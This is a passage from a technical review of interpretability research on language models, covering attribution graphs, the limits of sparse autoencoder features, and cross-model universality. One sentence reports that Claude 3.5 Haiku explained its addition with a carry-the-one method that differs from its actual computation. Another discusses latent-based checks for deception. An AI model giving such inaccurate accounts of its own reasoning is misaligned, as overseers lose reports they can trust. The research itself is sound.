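The program keeps only the nodes with the most influence on the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour. Researchers then group similar latents by hand. On a prompt about an acronym, for instance, three latents responded to "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter mattered.

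The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and the researchers test it by intervening on that model. They suppress a group of latents, usually by setting their activations to a negative multiple of the normal value, and check whether other latents and the model's answer change as predicted. Some of these checks are almost sure to succeed because the intervention method guarantees certain direct effects, so changes in the answer are more informative.

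### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might work out the state first, or it might have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contained both routes. In the first, Dallas latents activated Texas latents, and the word "capital" activated latents that promote the name of some capital. The Texas and capital latents together activated latents that promote "Austin". In the second, Dallas latents had direct positive connections to "Austin".

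When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas latents, the Texas latents became less active, but the latents promoting a capital hardly changed. The model then named other state capitals. When they suppressed the latents promoting a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

In the swap test, the researchers replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt to find the corresponding latents for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas latents and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain this answer, so the model must have a mechanism that maps a representation of a state to its capital. The test doesn't show how much of the usual answer, "Austin", comes from that mechanism and how much from the memorised link. Replacing Texas with a place that isn't a US state sometimes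 took a much stronger intervention, so the mechanism may handle such places less readily.

According to *ADAG* (2026), Arora and colleagues found a very similar circuit in another model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They too interpreted their graphs by hand, whereas *ADAG* describes a program that groups the nodes and writes the labels.

### Rhymes and sums

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began, although Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to choose a rhyming word only when it reached the end of a line. Suppressing the "rabbit" latents at the line break made the model write a different line ending in "habit", while the same kind of intervention at other positions had no effect.

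In 25 other poems, they activated a latent for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the next line with that word 70% of the time. This is strong evidence that the model can plan a rhyme. They found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder lacked the right latents.

For 36 + 59, the model used two routes at once. One produced an estimate near 92, and the other computed the last digit, 5, from the final 6 and 9. Together these gave 95. Suppressing the latents for the final 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing those for the final 9 should have given 92, as if the model had added 6 to 6, but it gave 91. When asked how it had found the answer, the model generated an explanation based on carrying the one, as taught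 in school.

The second route relies on latents that act like entries in an addition table. This intermediate step is needed because a latent can't detect "the sum is 5" directly if the two numbers affect its total input separately. In that case, the total for 1 + 4 plus the total for 2 + 3 equals the total for 1 + 3 plus the total for 2 + 4. If the first two totals are positive, at least one of the others must be too, so a latent that is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4.

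The latent for adding 6 and 9 was also active in citations of the journal *Polymer*, where the model seemed to predict the year of publication by adding a volume number ending in 6 to a year ending in 9. Replacing this latent with the one for adding 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

### What the graphs leave out

The published cases are ones where the method succeeded. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs covered only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They present the cases as proof that particular mechanisms exist and make no claim about how common those mechanisms are.

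Error nodes are one reason for the failures, because they affect other nodes but nobody can interpret them or trace what caused them. In one example graph for the research model, 61% of the influence on the output came from the prompt's tokens and 39% from error nodes. With separate transcoders for each layer, only 37% came from the tokens. When a request for malicious software was written with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why the model refused.

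The replacement can also produce the right output by a different method from the original model's. For example, a transcoder might memorise that 6 and 9 make 15 where the original model adds them. The two would then respond differently if a researcher changed the 9 to an 8. To check for such differences, Ameisen and colleagues ablated latents on 20 prompts and measured the effects on later latents. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted, which is fairly good. In another test, they made the same change in the original model and in its corrected replacement. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over later layers, so long chains in a graph are less trustworthy than single steps.

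Each graph also describes only one prompt. The weights between transcoder latents are the same for every prompt, so in principle they could provide a general map. But millions of latents share the residual stream, and many pairs that are never active together still have large weights between them. Giving more importance to latents that are often active together helps, though it misses cases where one latent reliably keeps another inactive. Comparing graphs is also difficult. On twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during", Ameisen and colleagues found no latent active on all twelve.

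### Explaining attention

Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they don't show why a head attends to a particular token, which earlier work on attention heads could explain. If "Aunt" appears again after "Aunt Sally", an induction head can supply "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" promoted this answer, but not how the head found it. Similarly, when Claude 3.5 Haiku chose "1945" from a list of dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer to the letter next to that date but didn't show how the model had recognised the date as correct.

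Ameisen and colleagues suggested a solution. If the vectors at both positions are sums of latents' directions, the attention score xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ becomes a sum over pairs of latents:

score = Σₛ Σₜ zₛ zₜ (dₛᵀ W_QK dₜ)

In the example, a large term might pair a latent for "this word is Aunt" with one for "the previous word was Aunt". The number of pairs is a difficulty, since 100 active latents at each position give 10,000 of them. In July 2025 Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, described a method that explains attention patterns through such interactions and adds them to attribution graphs. This answers the objection that the approach can't explain attention at all, but the earlier case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku treat attention as given.

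### Replications

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for making attribution graphs of models with public weights. Goodfire, an interpretability company, wrote its own version and tested it on a mechanism in GPT-2 small that researchers already partly understood. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model favours a two-digit ending above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found in 2023 that some of its MLP neurons suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones.

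Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 latents, many of them relevant to the task. The results were less tidy than those from the neurons. One influential latent mainly promoted years above 60 whatever the starting year, so it would promote 1762 as the end of a war that began in 1790. Another affected the answer only when the starting year was 1711. A third promoted even numbers after odd ones and was also active before the second half of pairs like "pros and cons".

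Goodfire acknowledges that the untidiness may come partly from choosing latents with a single prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues had studied the same task in the same model with prompts for all 100 possible starting years. They found latents that responded to starting years in a certain range and promoted the years after it, and a handful of these recovered most of the model's performance. But they used a transcoder for a single layer, so the choice of prompts may not be the only reason for the difference.

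Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode later pooled their replications and extensions in *The Circuits Research Landscape*. In it, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare studying AI models to biology, because the mechanisms in both emerge without anyone designing them. The collaboration shows that the method works outside the company that developed it, though that company's researchers also took part.

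### Could a different circuit explain the same behaviour?

More than one circuit may pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions. The networks were small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations.

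A network could check whether exactly one of A and B is true by computing "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". If it has enough neurons to compute both, either set of neurons may still give the right answer after a researcher removes the other.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the goal is to predict and control what a network does. Claims about how a network computes its answer may need stricter tests. Nobody can check every candidate circuit in a model like Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the number of alternatives that would fit the Austin prompt is unknown. The swap test directly supports the narrower claim that the model can use a representation of the state to find its capital, so that claim doesn't depend on the circuit being unique.

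## Are a sparse autoencoder's features the network's own units?

Attribution graphs use latents as their nodes, so the graphs are only as meaningful as the latents. Latents might be the parts that the model itself computes with, in which case an SAE discovers them. Or they might be one of many useful descriptions of the model's activations.

If a sparse autoencoder's latents were a complete list of a model's own parts, researchers could use them to check that nothing representing deception was active during a conversation. If latents are only a useful description, an inactive deception latent doesn't show that deception is absent. Grindrod also asks the philosophical question of whether language models build the meaning of "king" out of basic features such as "masculine" and "royal", or whether its meaning depends on its relations to other words. He defends the second view, which a fixed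 set of basic features would challenge.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) made it possible to test the stronger reading, that the features are the network's own units. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). Steering and ablation can't show that features are canonical, because a direction may affect the output without belonging to any such set.

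### Dictionary size

Latents often split when the dictionary is made larger. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64 text in a small dictionary and three in a larger one, which responded respectively to letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. If a model had a fixed set of units, a larger dictionary should add the missing ones and leave the others unchanged.

Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. They added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error. Some latents lowered the error, so they carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. For example, the SAE with 1,536 latents had one for "make sure", and the SAE with 768 had no similar latent. Other latents raised the error because they duplicated information, but they could replace related latents in the smaller SAE.

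These results show that small dictionaries are incomplete, but a canonical set of features could still exist, and a large enough dictionary might recover it. The greater difficulty is that latents in large dictionaries may represent combinations of features. Suppose a model has six feature directions, three for colours and three for shapes. An SAE with six latents, one per feature, uses two of them to represent a blue square. An SAE with nine can have a latent for each combination of colour and shape, and so use only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the SAE with nine latents, although the model has six features.

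To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE rebuilt each direction from about four of its own 2,304 latents. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into latents for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. A language model given only the descriptions of the parts picked the correct latent from five options 73% of the time.

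However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so much of a typical direction is not a sum of these parts. Directions can also overlap without one being composed of the others. In the toy models, features that occurred together sometimes had similar directions, so a model could have a distinct Einstein feature whose direction is close to those for science and Germany. The experiment shows that the directions share structure, but not that the model assembles Einstein from parts. Leask and colleagues were unsure whether canonical units exist, and advised researchers to choose a dictionary size that suits the task.

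### Absorption

Splitting does little harm if the new latents are easy to find, as when a latent for words starting with L splits into one for uppercase L and one for lowercase l. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) described a more troublesome kind of splitting, in which a general latent appears to remain intact but unexpectedly fails to activate on some inputs it should cover.

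Let a be the direction for "starts with S" and b the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Since "short" always starts with S, its activation vector is a + b. An SAE with one latent for each direction needs a total activation of 2 to rebuild this vector. A single latent with the direction (a + b)/√2 needs only √2, or about 1.41. The penalty is therefore lower if the "short" latent includes the S direction and the "starts with S" latent is inactive on that word. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption. They reproduced it with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorbed one when another occurred only alongside it.

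They then looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B by asking the model for the first letter of a word, a good test because the right answer is never in doubt. A latent from the Gemma Scope collection seemed to detect words starting with S, but it was inactive on "short", even though the model could spell it. A latent for the word "short" was active instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S direction that a probe had found, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of the S direction.

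Ablating the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. The effect was no longer significant when Chanin and colleagues first removed the part of the latent's direction that pointed along S. The model was therefore using the information about the letter, which the SAE had moved to a latent labelled as representing a word.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the main latents are completely inactive and a single other latent dominates. Matryoshka SAEs are designed to reduce the problem. When a latent is used as a detector, reading more of its activating examples won't reveal the failures caused by absorption, because the latent is inactive in those cases.

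In the opposite arrangement, which Zhang and Wang call sharding, several latents share a direction but respond in different contexts. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent responded to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". The cosine similarity between their decoder directions was 0.74. The first was active on 316 tokens and the second on 57, but only seven of these tokens activated both. Adding either direction to the model's activations raised the logit of the word "aim" by a similar amount (0.56 and 0.61). If the model uses the direction as its unit, the SAE has split one unit into two latents.

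Dominant latents are especially likely to have near-duplicates. Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 SAEs, and in the median SAE the most dominant quarter of latents had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates per latent as the average. Given a latent's label, a language model correctly ranked three examples by activation 61.8% of the time for the dominant quarter and 64.1% for the rest. Guessing would give 17%. The gap in interpretability is small, and two of the seven designs didn't show it clearly. The duplication is a bigger concern for circuit tracing, because dominant latents make up much of a graph.

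### Random seeds

An SAE starts with random weights. If its features are the model's own units, two training runs that differ only in those starting weights should produce the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training two SAEs, each with about 32,000 latents, on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, with the same data in the same order.

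Latents have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other and maximizes the average similarity. They ran it separately on the encoder and decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared, and the share was 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B. When they compared nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one appeared in none of the others.

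Many of the unshared latents had convincing labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the latent matched to it in the other SAE was almost unrelated. A clear label therefore does not guarantee that another run would find the same latent. Larger dictionaries reduced the overlap between runs, and longer training increased it. SAEs with an L1 penalty also overlapped more across runs than TopK SAEs did. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

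The best reply comes from a much larger experiment in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), in which Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on the residual stream of GPT-2. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. Most latents recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few were in between.

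Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing unstable ones. This was true even though they removed four unstable latents for every stable one, because unstable latents were active less often. Unstable latents mostly responded to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels, compared with 11% for stable latents.

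Gerasimov and colleagues also argue that unstable latents from different runs describe the same region of activation space in different ways. Suppose one run finds the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another finds (0.67, 0.67, 0.33), (−0.67, 0.33, 0.67) and (0.33, −0.67, 0.67). The cosine similarity between directions from different runs never exceeds 0.67, so no latent recurs at a threshold of 0.7, but both sets span the same three-dimensional space. In the experiment, the subspace spanned by one run's unstable latents closely approximated those from other runs.

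The overlap between the subspaces spanned by unstable latents in different SAEs is evidence that these latents aren't noise. However, the subspaces take up around 60% of the available dimensions, and subspaces that large would overlap considerably by chance. The finding also undermines the claim that each latent is a unit, because SAEs with different starting weights recover a similar subspace but divide it up differently. The stable latents remain reasonable candidates for the model's own units, at least in GPT-2.

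### Transformers with random weights

A latent could recur in every run and still reflect the text more than what the model has learned. To test for this, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models after replacing the models' weights with random numbers that kept each weight matrix's original mean and variance. A language model labelled 100 latents from each SAE, then used the labels to judge which tokens would activate them.

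In many settings, the scores for the random models were close to those for the trained models. The gap was wider for the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference between trained and random versions of their one-layer model. In a further control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred. The scores then fell almost to chance.

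The control suggests that a random transformer can score well because a given word always starts from the same vector, and random layers may preserve enough of that vector for a latent to detect the word. The label "the word 'river'" would then be correct, but it would describe the input rather than a learned computation.

Heap and colleagues measured how many distinct tokens activated each latent. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties. In the random models, latents in later layers still responded to only one or a few. The experiment shows that a high average score for labels is poor evidence of learned features, and that researchers should compare it with the score for a random model. Given the difference in later layers, it doesn't show that the latents of trained models are artefacts.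 Nor does it affect evidence from interventions, such as the swap from Texas to California, since a random model has no correct answer to change.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

A complete set of units should preserve what the model can do. Gao and colleagues' SAE for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss, yet when its reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4's loss was only as good as that of a model trained with 10% of the compute.

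The two figures are compatible because they use different scales. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 2.2 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces a layer's activations and to 12 when those activations are set to zero. The SAE then recovers 1 − 0.2/10 = 98% of the loss. But if training a model to a loss of 2.0 takes ten times as much compute as training it to 2.2, the missing 2% corresponds to nine-tenths of the training compute. That last improvement may distinguish a very capable model from a mediocre one.

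In a July 2024 Anthropic research update, Chris Olah suggested that the shortfall may arise because most features are too rare for an SAE to find. Features for some London boroughs, for example, were missing from the largest dictionary trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. Based on Claude's knowledge of San Francisco's shops and streets, Olah estimated that there were at least a hundred times as many features as that dictionary contained. He called the missing features a kind of dark matter.

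*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examines SAE errors. If an SAE lacks a latent for some feature, the resulting error is the feature's direction multiplied by the feature's strength. When that direction doesn't overlap much with others, a linear function of the activation vector can calculate this error. Engels and colleagues fitted such functions to the errors of SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The functions predicted about half of the error, with a range from 15% to 72%.

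In the middle layers, the other half of the error stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active latents was fixed. A new SAE trained on this half reconstructed it badly and produced less interpretable latents. This half also raised the model's loss in proportion to its size. A slower method that searched for a better code for each activation vector reduced it only slightly, so the SAE's simple encoder is not the main cause.

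If the trend continues, adding latents will reduce the predictable half of the error and leave the rest. Olah's rare features could then account for only part of the loss. Nobody has established what makes up the remainder, but some of it might come from features that don't correspond to single directions.

### Circles and curves

The best-known example of such a feature is the days of the week. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, also from 2024, Engels and other colleagues reported that language models arrange the days in a circle. Neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart, so Monday might be at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78). Moving forward two days means turning by about 103 degrees, whatever the starting day. Interventions on the circle in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B changed the models' answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

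An SAE can describe the circle of days of the week with one latent per day, but the fact that Tuesday follows Monday is then visible only in how the latents' directions relate to one another. If the model calculates by moving around the circle, the whole circle is a better candidate for the network's unit than any point on it.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), from Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a more elaborate case. Claude 3.5 Haiku can tell when to start a new line in text of a fixed width, so it must track how many characters the line already contains. The model represents this count as a position on a manifold (a curve or surface), in this case a curve that bends through several dimensions. Individual latents respond to overlapping ranges of the count. Attention heads then rotate the curve so that the model can compare the current count with the line's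 width.

These findings contradict the idea that each feature has exactly one direction. Whether they contradict the linear representation hypothesis depends on what that means. In the same update, Olah acknowledged that *Toy Models of Superposition* had run two claims together. One is that features are one-dimensional. The other is that representations are linear in the mathematical sense, which he considered much more important. It requires two things:

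- The model represents several features at once by adding their vectors.
- Making a feature more intense makes its vector longer without turning it.

A circle can satisfy both conditions. Each day of the week has its own ray from the centre, and the distance along the ray gives the intensity. Adding a direction would still steer the model towards Tuesday. Olah thought most interpretability methods could adapt to features like this with little change, whereas a failure of mathematical linearity would mean going "back to the drawing board". Engels, Smith and Tegmark mention one apparent failure, in which small recurrent networks trained on an artificial task had features that do not lie in any linear subspace.

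Olah also suggested how to tell a circular feature from seven separate features that happen to lie on a circle. If the model represents midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, the positions in between have a meaning too, so the feature is probably continuous. But a continuous feature contains infinitely many rays, and none of them is special. An SAE has to cover it with a finite number of latents, and nothing in the model determines their number or positions. This would explain some of the splitting and some of the variation between seeds, but it would also mean that those latents are not the network's own units.

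### The atomic-features theory

The most direct defence of the stronger reading is recent. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, start from the assumption that a model's activations have the form

f(x) = Az(x)

where each column of A is the direction of one atomic feature, and z(x) lists the features' strengths on the text x. At most K of them are active at a time. Peng and colleagues proved that if a smaller dictionary also describes every activation exactly, it must use at least 2K features on some texts. Their illustration is someone who invents the word "sidewalktree" for a tree beside a pavement. It saves a word in the usual case, but describing a tree on its own then takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk".

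The proof assumes that every combination of K features can occur. Leask and colleagues' example of coloured shapes doesn't meet this condition, because no shape is both blue and green. Nine combined latents can therefore be sparser than the six true features. Real features may exclude one another in the same way, so the theorem doesn't settle whether a sparse autoencoder's features are the network's own units.

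A second theorem implies that a dictionary too small to hold every atomic feature recovers the most common ones first, if it allows the right number of active latents. A larger dictionary should then keep the features of a smaller one and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a text into a single vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 90 million texts.

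Two directions counted as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, which is very unlikely by chance but allows them to be up to 45 degrees apart. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73% of directions for the first model and 69% for the second had a match in every larger SAE. Common features were the most likely to persist. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, the figure was never above 15% and was usually close to zero.

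The theory also predicts that general features lost through splitting or absorption will return in a large enough dictionary. Peng and colleagues found cases of this. The table shows, for gemini-embedding-2, what percentage of words with each beginning activated the most general latent for words starting with "a".

| Latents in the SAE | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
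| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle row, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had absorbed the general feature. But the largest SAE also had 128 active latents per text, while the smaller two had 32. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 in all of them, the dip disappeared. Excessive sparsity may therefore cause more of the splitting than dictionary size does. This fits Chanin and colleagues' finding that sparser SAEs have more absorption, though in their tests, allowing more active latents also made the first-letter latents less precise.

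The theory can also account for manifolds. If atomic features tend to be active together in a regular pattern, their sum can trace a curve even when their directions are unrelated. Peng and colleagues found small sets of latents that reproduced the curves for dates and colours. In that case, a curve and a set of atomic features would be two descriptions of the same thing, and observing the curve would not show which of them the model uses.

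It is unclear how far these results apply to language models. An embedding model's vector is its final output and is meant to record what a text is about. A language model's residual stream also has to carry grammar, position and intermediate results for later layers, and much of this may be less sparse or less like a list of topics. Persistence is also a property of the SAEs, so it can't show that a model computes with the persistent features. The regularities might come from the texts, as Heap and colleagues' results with random transformers suggest. Repeating the experiment on an embedding model with random weights would help to test this.

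Peng and colleagues propose testing residual streams next. Evidence from language models is mixed. In GPT-2, most latents recurred across 96 runs, but in Llama 3 8B, two SAEs, each about the size of Peng and colleagues' largest, shared fewer than a third of their latents.

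## Do different networks learn the same features and circuits?

*Zoom In* gave anecdotal evidence for universality from two families of neurons, curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, which had been found in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. A couple of low-level features had also appeared in networks trained to recognise places instead of ImageNet's categories. Olah and colleagues did not know whether such features were typical or exceptional.

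Their example of fur and dogs' bodies shows why similar activations aren't enough. Suppose 100 of 1,000 image patches show fur, 90 of those also show a dog's body, and no other patch does. If one neuron outputs 1 for fur and another outputs 1 for dogs' bodies, and both output 0 otherwise, their correlation is 0.94, even though they detect different things. Their outputs differ on only ten patches. They therefore also wanted to see the same weights between matching features in each network.

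Networks could share features, circuits or only algorithms. If they share a feature, researchers can reuse its label and the tests that established it. If they share a circuit, researchers can also reuse the wiring diagram and predict what removing a part will do in a network they haven't studied. If they share only an algorithm, researchers know which steps to look for but still have to find the neurons or directions that carry them out in each new network.

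### Neurons in retrained models

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for shared features under favourable conditions. They compared five GPT-2 medium models trained on the same data from different random starting weights. They ran 100 million tokens through all five and, for each of the 98,304 neurons in one model, found the neuron in each of the others with the most similar activations.

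With so many candidates, a neuron's best match will look fairly similar to it by chance. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search with random mixtures of neurons and subtracted the resulting correlation. For example, if a neuron's best matches have an average correlation of 0.8, and its best matches among the mixtures average 0.25, its excess correlation is 0.55. Only 1,253 neurons, or 1.3%, had an excess above 0.5. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 small.

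These few neurons usually had clear meanings. One was active when the previous token contained a comma, another was active in medical text, and a third made the model less likely to predict numbers between 1700 and 2050. A neuron with a close match in one copy tended to have a close match in all of them, usually at a similar depth. A follow-up study, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), reports that zeroing the universal neurons changed the model's predictions far more than zeroing all the others, which is surprising if there are so few of them.

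The low percentage is strong evidence that most neurons do not recur. It is weaker evidence about features, because two copies could represent the same feature with different combinations of neurons, which this method would miss.

### Dictionaries shared between language models

Sparse autoencoders allow a comparison that doesn't depend on single neurons. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, paired latents from different models by their activations. They discarded duplicate matches, pairs that responded to things like punctuation, and pairs with no top token in common. This typically left about 20% of the pairs. They then tested whether the remaining latents had similar geometric relationships in both models.

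For one pair of middle layers in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, the similarity score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. That score allows each set of directions to be stretched and rotated to fit the other. A measure that compares the distances between latents gave only 0.195, still far above chance. The models in each comparison were close relatives and the filtering favoured good matches, so the result is best read as evidence that some features recur, and Lan and colleagues also found many that did not.

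Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained one dictionary for four models from different developers (Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3), each with about a billion parameters. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, so a latent can have a different direction in each model, but training encourages it to be active on the same text in all four. The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for SAEs trained on each model separately.

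Training rewards agreement, so a model left out of the original training provides a better test. Ognev and colleagues froze the dictionary and trained only a new encoder and decoder for Tencent's Hunyuan-1.8B. These reconstructed Hunyuan's activations as well as an SAE trained for Hunyuan alone. The test isn't fully independent, because the new encoder still learned to choose the same latents as the original models.

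*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which small trained adapters translated several models' activations into a common space. With 32 latents active on each input, any two models shared about 24. This was also true of pairs that included OLMo, even though the SAE was not trained on OLMo's activations.

These experiments suggest that researchers could reuse some labels across models. In *SharedSAE*, a label that was clear for at least one model usually described the latent well in the others, but only about 17% of latents had such a label. A latent's effect on a model's output was less consistent than its meaning. Effect scores had an average correlation of only 0.48 between models, so researchers would need to test the effects again in each model.

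All the models also process the same text, which alone could make their latents agree. Repeating the comparison with random transformers, as Heap and colleagues did for labels, would show how much of the agreement comes from learning.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Researchers can also compare whole representations without identifying any features. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one learns from images and another from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis.

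One test compares a vision model with a language model, using photographs and their captions. The vision model turns each photograph into a vector, and the language model does the same for each caption. For each photograph-caption pair, researchers list the ten nearest neighbours in each model and count how many appear on both lists. If three do, the overlap is 30%. With 1,001 pairs, unrelated models would have an average overlap of 1%, because each list contains 10 of the 1,000 other pairs.

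Other measures compare the overall geometry of the networks' representations. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that these measures give even unrelated networks a positive score, which grows with the number of dimensions. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. This takes 144 comparisons for two 12-layer models but 2,304 for two 48-layer models, so larger models seem more alike even if they aren't.

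To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items in one model, which destroys any real correspondence, and repeated the whole procedure many times. They counted only the similarity that exceeded what shuffling produced. The apparent convergence in overall geometry largely disappeared. The overlap between neighbours remained, but the models did not agree on how far apart the neighbours were. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast is hard to interpret.

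Some critics object to the "Platonic" part. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models' representations are similar but finds no good reason to attribute the similarity to convergence on an underlying reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on correlation can't determine what a representation is about, a problem that also arises with the fur and dog detectors.

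The surviving result is of limited use for circuits research. Two models may both place Siamese cats near tabbies, but one might do so because of a feature for whiskers and the other because of a feature for fur. Knowing that both models place the same inputs close together doesn't tell a researcher which feature labels or circuits will carry over from one to the other.

### Circuits and algorithms

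Some circuits recur in different language models. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in models of many sizes, and the circuit that links Dallas to Austin has a close counterpart in Llama 3.1 8B. But researchers seldom check whether a circuit recurs. *Position* (2026), a paper that urges the field to study training, points out that researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 small typically don't know whether it exists in GPT-2 medium or in a copy trained with another random seed.

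Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, chose tasks simple enough for them to work out each network's whole method. The networks learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group, for example by adding hours on a clock or by performing one rearrangement of five objects after another. On a clock with n hours, the networks' method gives each possible answer c to a + b the score

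score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n)

up to a positive weight on each term. The sum covers a few frequencies k, which differ from network to network. The score is highest at the right answer, where every cosine is 1.

Suppose one network uses only waves of frequency k = 1 and another only waves of frequency k = 5, and both have to add 5 hours to 9 o'clock. Both give the correct answer, 2 o'clock, a score of 1. The next-highest score, 0.87, goes to 1 and 3 o'clock in the first network and to 7 and 9 o'clock in the second. The networks use the same algorithm with different features, and if noise caused errors, they would make different ones.

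For groups in general, matrices take the place of the waves. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks of two designs on seven groups, with four random seeds for each combination, and all the networks used versions of this algorithm. But 50 networks trained on rearrangements of five objects learned different sets of matrices, and different numbers of them. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the evidence supported weak universality, in which networks share general principles, but not strong universality, in which they share specific features and circuits.

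Barez and colleagues point out that if only weak universality holds, even a complete understanding of one model may not generalise to others.

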